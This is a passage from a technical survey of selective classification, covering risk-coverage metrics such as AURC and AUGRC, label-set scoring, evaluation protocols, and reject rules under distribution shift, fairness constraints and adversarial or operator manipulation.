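The same examples can also be used to defend AURC. In the table of ten predictions, the classifier with errors at ranks 4, 5 and 6 makes no errors when it accepts 10%, 20% or 30% of cases, while the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10 gets its most confident prediction wrong. The first classifier is less accurate overall, but it is the better choice for accepting only the most confident fifth of cases, and AURC ranks it higher.

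AURC and AUGRC differ only in how they weight the acceptance rates. AURC weights all rates equally. AUGRC uses the generalised risk, which is the selective risk times the acceptance rate, so the selective risk at 90% acceptance counts nine times as much as the selective risk at 10%. The requirement that AURC does not meet depends on taking AUROC as the measure of ranking quality. AUROC rises by the same amount whether a misordered pair is corrected at the top of the ranking or at the bottom, and a user who cares mainly about the top has no reason to accept this equal weighting.

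AURC is still more common than AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) recommends AURC as a holistic measure of ranking because it covers every threshold, although AUGRC does too. Some studies report both, such as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026).

### Estimating AURC from a finite test set

An AURC computed on a test set only estimates the population value. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues defined that value and studied how well the usual formula estimates it. They showed that AURC is an average of the losses on individual cases, each multiplied by the weight −ln(1 − q), where q is the fraction of cases with lower confidence. The weights average to 1, so AURC counts confident errors more, and doubtful ones less, than the ordinary error rate does.

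On a test set, nobody knows the true share q of the population that a case outranks. The usual formula in effect replaces the weight with

1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − r + 1),

where r is the rank counted from the least confident case. Zhou and colleagues also study −ln(1 − r/(n + 1)), which is always slightly lower. For the most confident of ten cases the two weights are 2.93 and 2.40. Both are biased on a finite sample, but the resulting estimates approach the population value at a rate of √(ln n / n). Four times as many test cases therefore cut the error roughly in half.

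Zhou and colleagues checked this on image classifiers and on models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. They split each test set into samples of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared the estimates with the full-set value. Both estimates converged to it. The SELE loss of Franc and colleagues stayed too low, and doubling it usually made it too high, so it is a poor substitute for AURC for reporting results. It did better as a training loss. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had an AURC of 0.0497 with cross-entropy and 0.0447 with either SELE or the usual AURC estimate.

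Published areas also depend on details of the calculation. If many inputs have the same confidence, their order in the file can affect the result. *ShiftGuard* removes this effect by using the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) reports that the average AURC over five test folds can differ appreciably from the AURC of the pooled predictions. Each fold was calibrated with its own temperature, so equal confidences from different folds didn't mean the same thing.

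### A better classifier can look like a better rejector

Both areas measure accuracy and confidence ranking together. For example, one classifier could be right 90% of the time but have random confidence, while another could be right 60% of the time but rank every right answer above every wrong one.

| | Random confidence | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
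| AURC | 0.100 | 0.094 |
| AUGRC | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Selective risk at 60% acceptance | 10% | 0% |

AUGRC gives a better score to the classifier whose confidence is worthless. That may be reasonable when choosing a complete system that will answer most inputs, but the score is a poor measure of the rejector. A better classifier can therefore make its rejector look good, as Feng and colleagues found for SelectiveNet and related methods.

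A common correction is to measure the gap to an ideal ranking, as Rabanser did on CIFAR-100. Rabanser and Papernot define this gap at each acceptance rate. The ideal accuracy is 100% until the acceptance rate exceeds the classifier's overall accuracy a, and then a divided by the acceptance rate. The average gap is the excess AURC, which still depends on accuracy. A random score has an excess of 0.095 on a classifier with 90% accuracy and 0.306 on one with 60%. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, but it ignores how many errors there are. Reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside AURC or excess AURC shows whether a gain came from accuracy or ranking.

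### Acceptance rates nobody would use

An area also averages over acceptance rates that don't matter for the application. A hospital that installs a system to save radiologists' time won't run it at 5% acceptance, yet AURC counts the selective risk there as much as the risk at 80%. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a reject policy that did best at acceptance rates of 50% to 70% and worse at 80%. The policy had a good area but missed more cases of the critical classes at 80% than another policy did. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range when that range is known.

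Selective risk at a few fixed acceptance rates is easier to interpret. *ShiftGuard* reports it at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* instead reports the acceptance rate at several limits on the risk and checks on separate data whether the system stays within each limit. An operator who has to stay below a maximum error rate can use these results more directly.

If a rejection has a known cost, the better classifier is the one with the lower average cost at its best threshold, which may not be the one with the lower AURC. In the table of ten predictions, two classifiers have 80% accuracy. The first has errors at ranks 5 and 6, and the second at ranks 1 and 10. At a rejection cost of 0.1, the first should accept four cases, for an average cost of 0.06, while the second should reject everything, for a cost of 0.10. At a rejection cost of 0.3, the second should accept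 nine cases, for an average cost of 0.13, while the first can't get below 0.18. The second classifier is therefore better at the higher rejection cost, even though its AURC is twice as high. Both have the same AUGRC.

The cost of an error may vary too. AURC can't distinguish a system that errs on medication doses from one that errs on practice algebra if the errors have the same ranks. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, therefore gave each of 15,000 questions its own cost L for a wrong answer. Language models judged groups of four questions, naming the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm, and a statistical model turned these choices into costs. A right answer earns 1, and an unnecessary refusal costs 2. The best policy is then to answer when the probability of being right is at least

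(L − 2)/(L + 1),

which is 50% for L = 5 and 86% for L = 20.

Half of the questions have no proper answer, for instance because of a false premise, and refusing those also earns a score of 1. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, the most of 20 language models, but its utility score was only 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.6 Flash correctly answered 62% and had the highest utility score, 0.82. Much of the difference in score must come from the unanswerable questions, of which Gemini refused 92% and GPT-5.6 Sol 62%. The main comparison used only the decision to answer or refuse, so it measures how well the models choose when to answer but not how finely they rank their answers by confidence.

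### Separating the classifier from the rejector

*Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) treats the rejector as a second classifier whose task is to separate the first classifier's correct answers from its errors. Suppose a system answers 800 of 1,000 inputs and gets 40 of those 800 wrong, and that it would have got 60 of the 200 rejected inputs wrong.

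| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor is right | 760 | 140 |
| Predictor is wrong | 40 | 60 |

They propose three measures:

- **Nonrejected accuracy** is the accuracy on accepted inputs, here 760/800 or 95%. It equals 1 minus the selective risk.
- **Classification quality** is the share of correct decisions, which are right answers accepted and wrong ones rejected. Here it is 820/1,000, or 82%.
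- **Rejection quality** is the ratio of wrong to right answers among rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio for all inputs. Here it is (60/140)/(100/900), or 3.9. A rejector that chose at random would get about 1.

At a given threshold, the acceptance rate, nonrejected accuracy and classification quality together determine the whole table, so readers can reconstruct it from a paper that reports all three.

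Without a reject option, 90% of the system's decisions would have been correct, so the rejector made things worse as measured by classification quality. This measure implies a rejection cost of 0.5, because for a fixed predictor, one threshold has a higher classification quality than another exactly when it has a lower average cost at c = 0.5. The conclusion may change at a lower rejection cost. The predictor would have been wrong on 30% of the rejected inputs, so rejecting them lowers the average cost whenever c is below 0.3. Condessa and colleagues generalise this to any two thresholds and give the range of costs for which each is better.

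Hendrickx and colleagues point out that rejection quality favours systems that reject very few inputs. A rejector that rejects a single wrong answer and accepts everything else has an infinite rejection quality, even if 99 of the answers it accepts are also wrong.

Measures at a single threshold are useful when computing a full curve takes too much computation. Condessa and colleagues classified the pixels of an aerial image of farmland with a method that uses neighbouring pixels and treats rejection as an extra class. They had to rerun the whole method for each new rejection rate, and SelectiveNet has the same problem. When two such systems accept different shares of inputs, some comparisons don't depend on the penalty for a rejection, as long as it is no higher than the penalty for an error. For example, if both systems misclassify the same number of accepted inputs, the one that rejects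 fewer inputs is better.

### Measuring label sets

Evaluating label sets takes at least two measures, and Chzhen and colleagues use the miss rate and the average set size. Either is easy to lower if the other is allowed to rise, so it is best to compare two methods' average set sizes at the same miss rate, or their miss rates at the same average set size.

Label coverage can differ widely between small and large sets, which the overall figure doesn't show. In the earlier example, where a threshold of 0.26 gave A, B and C the sets {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2}, overall label coverage was 79.3%, but it was 90% for the single-label set and 74% for the pairs. A user sees the size of each set and may assume that a larger one is more likely to contain the correct label. Wang and colleagues measured gaps of this kind on ImageNet.

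Chzhen and colleagues checked coverage by class because they couldn't measure it for each input from a test set. Their label sets for ImageNet were meant to keep the miss rate below a limit on every input, but with the network's original probabilities, many classes exceeded it. Temperature scaling helped, but it took an added safety margin to bring roughly nine in ten classes within the limit.

Coverage by class is noisy when each class has few test examples. If label sets had a true coverage of 95% in every class, and each class had 50 test images, about 38 of 1,000 classes would still show coverage of 88% or less by chance, so the lowest class coverage is a poor summary. Percentiles across classes are more stable, though chance widens their spread too.

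When a system acts only on single-label answers, the share of sets with one label matters more than the average set size. Evaluations should report this share with the error rate among single-label sets, which can be much higher than the overall miss rate. They should also report the share of empty sets, because empty sets lower the average size without helping anyone choose a label.

### Scoring a set with one number

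Discounted accuracy is the simplest single score for comparing many methods. A set of m labels scores 1/m if it contains the true label and 0 otherwise. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) illustrates a flaw in this measure with two doctors. "Doctor random" guesses one diagnosis at random, and "doctor vacuous" always names all the possible ones. With two possible diseases, the first scores 1 or 0 and the second always scores 0.5, so both average 0.5. But a hospital manager who dislikes risk should prefer doctor vacuous, who admits to not knowing.

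A more basic problem with discounted accuracy is that, when the posteriors are known, no label set has a higher expected score than a guess at the most likely label. A set's expected score is the average posterior of its labels, which can't be higher than the largest posterior.

*Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) derives a measure that allows for this dislike of risk. A credal classifier works with a set of probability distributions instead of one, and often returns several labels. The measure applies a utility function to each answer's discounted accuracy. The utility is still 1 for a correct single label and 0 for an answer that omits the true label, but a pair containing the true label scores more than 0.5. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) uses two versions, u65 and u80, in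 which such a pair scores 0.65 or 0.80. For single-label answers the utility equals ordinary accuracy, so set-valued and ordinary classifiers can be compared in one table.

For sets of any size, both versions follow the formula

δ/m − γ/m²,

with δ = 1.6 and γ = 0.6 for u65, and δ = 2.2 and γ = 1.2 for u80. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls these values typical. A correct set of four labels earns 0.36 under u65 and 0.475 under u80. The table scores three rules on inputs A, B and C.

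| Rule | A | B | C | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely label | {1} | {1} | {1} | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Chow's rule, rejection cost 0.3 | {1} | all | all | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Every label with a posterior of at least 0.2 | {1} | {1, 2} | all | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Always guessing scores slightly higher than Chow's rule under u65, but Chow's rule scores clearly higher under u80. Partial rejection beats both under either utility, but not under plain discounted accuracy. Reporting only one of these scores therefore means deciding for the reader how much credit a pair of labels should get.

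Other scores give different amounts of credit for a correct set. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (2019) lists several, including the F₁ measure from information retrieval, in which a correct set of m labels earns 2/(1 + m). A correct pair then earns 0.67, close to the 0.65 it earns under u65. If a correct set earns 1 whatever its size, the average score is the label coverage. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) lets users set the balance between accuracy and precision. Utility-discounted accuracies are still in common use, according to *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (2026).

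Scores such as u80 fit some applications badly. With 1,000 labels, returning all of them scores about 0.002 even under u80, so a full rejection counts almost as a miss. If an expert handles rejected inputs for a fixed fee, a full rejection is worth much more than that, and the evaluation should use the fee.

### A sound protocol

A fair test needs separate data for training the classifier, setting the threshold and measuring the result. Chzhen and colleagues split 50,000 ImageNet images in half, drew the cases for setting the threshold from one half and measured label coverage and set size on the other. A method that learns a rejector from labelled examples needs additional data to train it, and in a fair comparison the competing methods can use the same examples in any way. Researchers should also choose the measure before the test. In the experiments by Traub and colleagues, the best training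 settings for the same method differed between AURC and AUGRC, so someone who tries both and reports the better result has tuned on the test data.

If a system has a target acceptance rate, the paper should also report the rate it achieved. With a target of 70%, a network that accepts 60% of inputs will usually show a lower selective risk than one that accepts 77%, even if its score is no better. Re-thresholding both to accept exactly 70% of the test cases gives a fair comparison of the scores, but it doesn't show how far each system would miss its target in use, so the results before and after re-thresholding are both useful. Rejected inputs shouldn't count as correct in either. The thyroid study, for instance, assigned them to a separate pathway for review by a radiologist and didn't count them as diagnosed.

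Every learned rejector needs a comparison with softmax response on the same trained network. Otherwise a gain from better training can look like a gain from better rejection. A second comparison, with softmax response on an ordinarily trained network, shows whether the special training was worthwhile. Softmax response is a strong baseline, since none of the other 12 scores that Traub and colleagues tested beat it consistently across their datasets and the altered versions of them. It should also get the same tuning as its competitors, including a temperature or logit normalisation chosen to improve ranking.

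Repeated splits show how much the result depends on which cases set the threshold and which ones test it. Chzhen and colleagues drew the threshold data ten times and reported the standard deviation. For label coverage, this variation can easily be calculated. It has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points with a 90% target, 999 held-out cases and 1,000 test cases, so a single result of 88.5% does not indicate a faulty method.

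Resplitting the data doesn't show how much the network would change if it were retrained. Traub and colleagues averaged most of their results over five training runs, but used two for BREEDS and ten for the tissue images. They also compared each pair of scores on the same bootstrap samples and corrected for the number of comparisons. They advise against choosing a score for an application by its average rank alone, because the significant differences between scores sometimes disagreed with the order of the average ranks.

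## Reject rules under changed data and attack

The guarantees and test results described so far assume that a system receives the same kind of inputs in use as in its held-out data. That assumption fails when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts admitting sicker patients, or when someone designs inputs to fool the system.

### Where the guarantees break

The binomial bound on selective risk assumes that accepted answers are as likely to be wrong in use as in the held-out population, which may not be true once the inputs change. Conformal prediction assumes that a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores, but correct labels tend to score worse in a harder population.

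This can happen even if every conditional risk stays the same. Suppose a system accepts easy inputs, which the predictor gets wrong 0.25% of the time, and hard ones, which it gets wrong 4% of the time. The 1,000 accepted held-out cases consist of 800 easy ones with 2 errors and 200 hard ones with 8. With 10 errors in 1,000, the 95% upper bound is 1.7%, and it is valid, because the true selective risk is 1%. Now the mix reverses, so that 80% of accepted inputs are hard. The selective risk becomes

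0.2 · 0.25% + 0.8 · 4% = 3.25%,

nearly twice the bound. Label coverage can fall in the same way. If label sets miss the true label for 5% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, coverage drops from 90% to 75%.

Chow's rule with a fixed rejection cost still works after this change if its posteriors remain accurate, because it decides each input separately. A rule that limits selective risk has to adapt. With a 2% limit, the operator could accept both kinds of input before the change, but only the easy ones and about 22% of the hard ones afterwards. El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule for noise-free problems still makes no errors as long as the true function stays the same, although it may accept far fewer inputs.

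In statistics, covariate shift means a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves p(y | x) the same. Some papers on rejection use the term more loosely. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), for example, requires only that the set of possible labels stay the same. Blurring photographs fits this looser definition, but it may change p(y | x) by making the labels harder to determine. The corrections described below assume that p(y | x) stays the same.

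### Scores that rank shifted images better

A threshold can fail under shift because the mix of inputs has changed, as in the example, or because the confidence score no longer ranks inputs well. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) studied the ranking problem in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*. They tested scores on mixtures of ordinary images, degraded images, and images that a novelty rejector should catch because their true label isn't on the classifier's list.

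They object to softmax response because rescaling the logits, as temperature scaling does, can change how it ranks inputs by confidence. They propose the logit margin instead, which is the largest logit minus the second largest. For logits of −2, −3 and −3 the margin is 1, and for 0, −0.1 and −3 it is 0.1. Rescaling multiplies both margins by the same number, so their order can't change. A second version, the geometric margin, first converts each logit into a distance from that class's boundary in the network's last layer.

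The table gives results for EVA, a pretrained network that classifies 88.8% of ImageNet images correctly. Each figure is the selective risk averaged over a range of acceptance rates.

| Test images | Softmax response, rates up to 10% | Logit margin, rates up to 10% | Softmax response, all rates | Logit margin, all rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.20% | 0.16% | 3.38% | 2.39% |
| With degraded images | 4.52% | 0.24% | 5.93% | 4.77% |
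| With unlisted labels | 13.1% | 1.04% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| With both | 5.21% | 0.34% | 6.56% | 5.43% |

When the test included images whose correct label was not among the classifier's options, the selective risk under softmax response rose again as the acceptance rate approached zero, because some of the most confident answers were on those images. Using the margin mostly avoided this rise.

However, the margin was already much better on ordinary ImageNet images, so most of the gain seems to come from repairing a poor confidence score, not from handling shift. Softmax response with a low enough temperature ranks inputs almost as the margin does, so it should give much of the same benefit, but Liang and colleagues didn't include a baseline with a tuned temperature. The margin did about as well as softmax response on two tasks with naturally shifted data, animal photographs from new locations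 and product reviews by new users. Averaged over all acceptance rates, the margin's risk was 10.0% on the photographs and 14.2% on the reviews, compared with 10.1% and 14.0% for softmax response.

Even with the better score, adding degraded images raised the average risk on ImageNet from 2.39% to 4.77%. A threshold chosen on clean images would therefore accept more errors than planned. Liang and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work, so their method has no guarantee. Rabanser's thesis also reports that shift widens the gap to an ideal ranking, from 0.004 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 0.106 on the most heavily corrupted ones. Lower accuracy accounts for part of that increase.

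### Reweighting the held-out cases

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, the old held-out cases can still be used. Each case gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in use) / (frequency of x in the held-out population),

and the estimated selective risk is the total weight of the accepted errors divided by the total weight of the accepted cases. In the example, easy cases get a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and hard cases get 0.8/0.2 = 4. The errors weigh 2 · 0.25 + 8 · 4 = 32.5 and all the cases weigh 1,000, which gives the correct 3.25%.

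The estimate now depends mostly on the 200 hard cases, so it is less certain. If the operator computes a separate binomial bound for each kind of input, at δ = 0.025 each, the bounds are 0.9% and 7.7%. Weighting them by the new mix gives an upper bound of about 6.4%, almost twice the estimate. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) likewise warns that large weights may require more held-out cases.

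Reweighting restores a guarantee under three conditions:

- The probability of each label given the input has not changed.
- Every kind of input that occurs in use could also have occurred in the held-out data.
- The operator knows the weights, or can bound the error in estimating them.

The second condition fails when a scanner produces a kind of image that nobody has labelled. It can also fail when the model helps choose its own inputs. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) studies optimisers that search for the best option a learned constraint allows. The chosen option often lies exactly on the edge of the allowed region, where ordinary held-out cases almost never fall. The paper proves that the weights don't exist in that case, so any guarantee has to be constructed for the chosen option itself.

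When the weights exist, they can be combined with several kinds of guarantee. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, give each new input a nonnegative number E such that the average of E times the loss is at most 1. The system accepts an input only if E is at least 1/α. The loss on an accepted input is then at most α · E times that loss, so the average loss over all inputs, counting rejected ones as zero, is at most α. Exchangeability ensures that E has the required property, and weights on the held-out cases extend the method to covariate shift. A second version limits the average loss per accepted input in a batch. Both guarantees hold on average over held-out sets.

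*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the operator must know about the weights. The system has to keep the selective risk below a limit and answer a minimum share of the new inputs. If it can't certify both, it certifies no threshold.

This is possible with known weights, but if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, more data may not help. For a risk limit and a minimum acceptance rate of 50% each, every valid method provably refuses at least half of the time on some problem that has a solution, whatever the sample size. This is because most inputs occur only once, so the operator cannot estimate from a sample how much more common each has become. A practical compromise is to divide the inputs into groups in advance and assume that the weight is constant within each group. The operator can then estimate the weights by counting and measure the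 acceptance rate using only unlabelled new inputs.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the method with known weights certified a threshold in 583, and its guarantee always held. With weights estimated by group, the guarantee also held, but the method certified a threshold in only 8 settings. A plug-in method without a guarantee violated the risk limit or the minimum acceptance rate in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues moved from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, their method certified no threshold. A valid correction therefore exists, but it can rarely certify a threshold when the weights are estimated.

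### Wider error gaps between groups

Rejection can lower the average error rate and still widen the gap between groups. In this example, a confidence threshold more than halves the overall error rate.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors without rejection | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) | 120 (12%) |
| People who get an answer | 800 | 60 | 860 |
| Errors among these answers | 30 (3.8%) | 20 (33%) | 50 (5.8%) |

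The gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to almost 30. In group A, 60 of the 100 rejected answers were wrong. In group B, only 10 of the 40 were, so rejecting answers at random would have worked better there. This can happen when a classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label well in group A but often points to the wrong label in group B, so the classifier makes confident mistakes there.

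*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) documented this effect and warned that it is easy to miss because average accuracy usually improves. The paper also found that rejection can work well when the classifier is equally accurate for all groups before rejection. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), the 2020 paper achieved this equal accuracy with group distributionally robust optimisation, which trains the classifier to do well on its worst group. This method requires a record of each training example's group.

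Differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect a model, can create the same problem. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation with 1,000 training points from one class and a single distant point from another. The model classified the distant point correctly when trained without privacy protection but got it wrong when trained with it. Stronger protection made the model more confident in the wrong answer, so a confidence threshold would not reject the point.

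### Fairer ways to abstain, and their costs

Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, measured how rejection affected groups defined by sex and race in US income data. When a random forest rejected the 20% of predictions it was least confident in, it wrongly predicted a low income less often for high-earning white men, but more often for high earners in other groups. The difference between the highest and lowest group error rates reached 40 percentage points.

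Their alternative also looks for unfair predictions. It first checks whether a person belongs to a subgroup for which the classifier's predictions look discriminatory. If so, it finds the 10 white men in the training data most similar to that person and the 10 most similar people from other groups. If the two sets' incomes differ greatly, it marks the prediction as unfair. The system sends confident unfair predictions to a human reviewer with the reason, and reverses unfair predictions made with low confidence.

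This cut the difference between groups to 20 points. Accuracy on accepted inputs was 80%, against 83% for ordinary rejection and 78% with no rejection. On data about reoffending, both reject rules reached 65% accuracy, and the fairer one narrowed the gaps less than it had on the earlier data. Another drawback is that the system changes some answers without review. The method also needs each person's sex and race, which an operator may not have.

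In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) adjusted an existing classifier to meet limits on unfairness and abstention, using only unlabelled data. In their experiments, moderate abstention removed the usual conflict between fairness and accuracy. Lenders and colleagues point out that this method handles only one sensitive attribute with two values, so it can't protect black women, for example, as a separate group.

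Rejection rates can also differ between groups. A lender usually has less data on people from under-represented groups, so its model is less certain about them and sends more of them to manual review. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, argue that this can be a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010, because those applicants wait longer and depend more on the individual loan officer. The officer doesn't know who will repay either, so there may be no gain in accuracy to make up for the delay.

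Sargeant and colleagues suggest showing uncertain predictions to the officer with a warning instead of withholding them. They consider this legally safer, though not free of risk. However, people often follow a model's advice even when it is wrong, and Sargeant and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the warning would improve decisions. Their argument is a legal analysis of two hypothetical systems and includes no measurements of either approach.

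*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes to abstain only where the evidence rules out every fair fixed prediction for a subgroup. The system then doesn't withhold answers from a small subgroup just because there is little data about it. But it also stops withholding answers that are merely uncertain, so it loses much of the error reduction that rejection is meant to provide.

All of these remedies depend on measuring gaps between groups, which is difficult when groups are small. If 20 people are sampled from a group with a true error rate of 40%, the measured rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore recommends hypothesis tests adapted to the size of each group. For the smallest groups, such a test can only be inconclusive because there is too little data.

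### Altered inputs

To get a wrong answer accepted, an attacker must change an input so that the predictor errs and the rejector still accepts. A bound from held-out data gives no protection, because the attacker chooses the inputs instead of drawing them from the population. Training a detector on known attacks helps only partly, since it must also recognise attacks absent from its training data, as *Learning to Verify* (2026) points out.

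Some classifiers come with a certificate that small changes can't alter the answer. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can replace it, where Φ⁻¹ is the quantile function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64. When the samples can't establish a p above one half, the classifier abstains.

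*Robust Privacy* (2026) uses such classifiers and counts every failed certification as an abstention, because leaving those inputs out would overstate the guarantee. The certificate covers only the inputs that pass, at the stated confidence and for changes up to the radius. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, since a classifier can be consistently wrong about an input and everything near it. In the paper's simulated attacks, the classifier must always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained, which would make the defence look better than it is.

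*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) offers a different certificate, which applies when an attacker alters a training example until the classifier mislabels it. With a stated probability, either the classifier abstains or the alteration was larger than a calculated minimum. Examples of different classes are rarely very close together in the network's internal representation, so the attacker has to change the input a lot. The proof assumes that changing an input by ε moves its representation by at most K · ε for some constant K. If K is large, a small alteration may move the representation far enough to cause a mislabel, so the certificate is weak.

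Neither certificate protects against an attacker who wants the system to reject inputs. A guarantee that the system will either resist the change or abstain still holds whenever it abstains, but too many rejections can overwhelm the people who handle them. Rabanser cites Lorenz and colleagues (2023), who showed that an attacker can cause these rejections by tampering with the training data. A drop in the acceptance rate during use can reveal such an attack, although a change in the inputs that no attacker caused could also lower it.

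### An operator who fakes uncertainty

The operator may also misuse the reject option. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could have its model report low confidence in them and send them into a long review, without formally refusing them a loan. Rabanser showed this is feasible by training models to report lower confidence for a chosen group while still predicting the correct answers. Accuracy hardly changes, so a check on accuracy alone would not detect the manipulation.

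| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Calibration error at the targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.114 |
| High income | married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.092 |
| Age from a photograph | white men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 0.329 |

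The manipulation affects calibration because the model is right about the targeted people much more often than its confidence scores indicate. The proposed check tests for this mismatch. An auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the operator commits to one model. The operator then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model's confidence and accuracy agree within a set tolerance in every confidence bin. This cryptographic method convinces the auditor that the calculation was done correctly without revealing the model.

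The check works only if the reference cases include enough of the targeted people. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser removed them from the reference set. The check can also miss targeted people when they share a confidence bin with many others. Suppose a bin holds 200 cases, all with 55% confidence. If accuracy is 55% on the 190 ordinary cases and 95% on the 10 targeted ones, it is 57% overall, only two points above the confidence. An operator can also make detection harder by lowering confidence less for the targeted people, but the system then rejects fewer of them.

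A failed check doesn't prove bad intent, since many models trained in good faith are poorly calibrated. The proof also takes much longer for larger models. It took less than a second per reference case for the loan and income models, but 333 seconds for the face model, or almost four days for 1,000 cases.

An operator could also pass the check by collecting less information about the people it wants to avoid. The model would then be genuinely uncertain about them and could still be well calibrated. An auditor couldn't detect this from the model's confidence scores and would have to find out whether better data were available.
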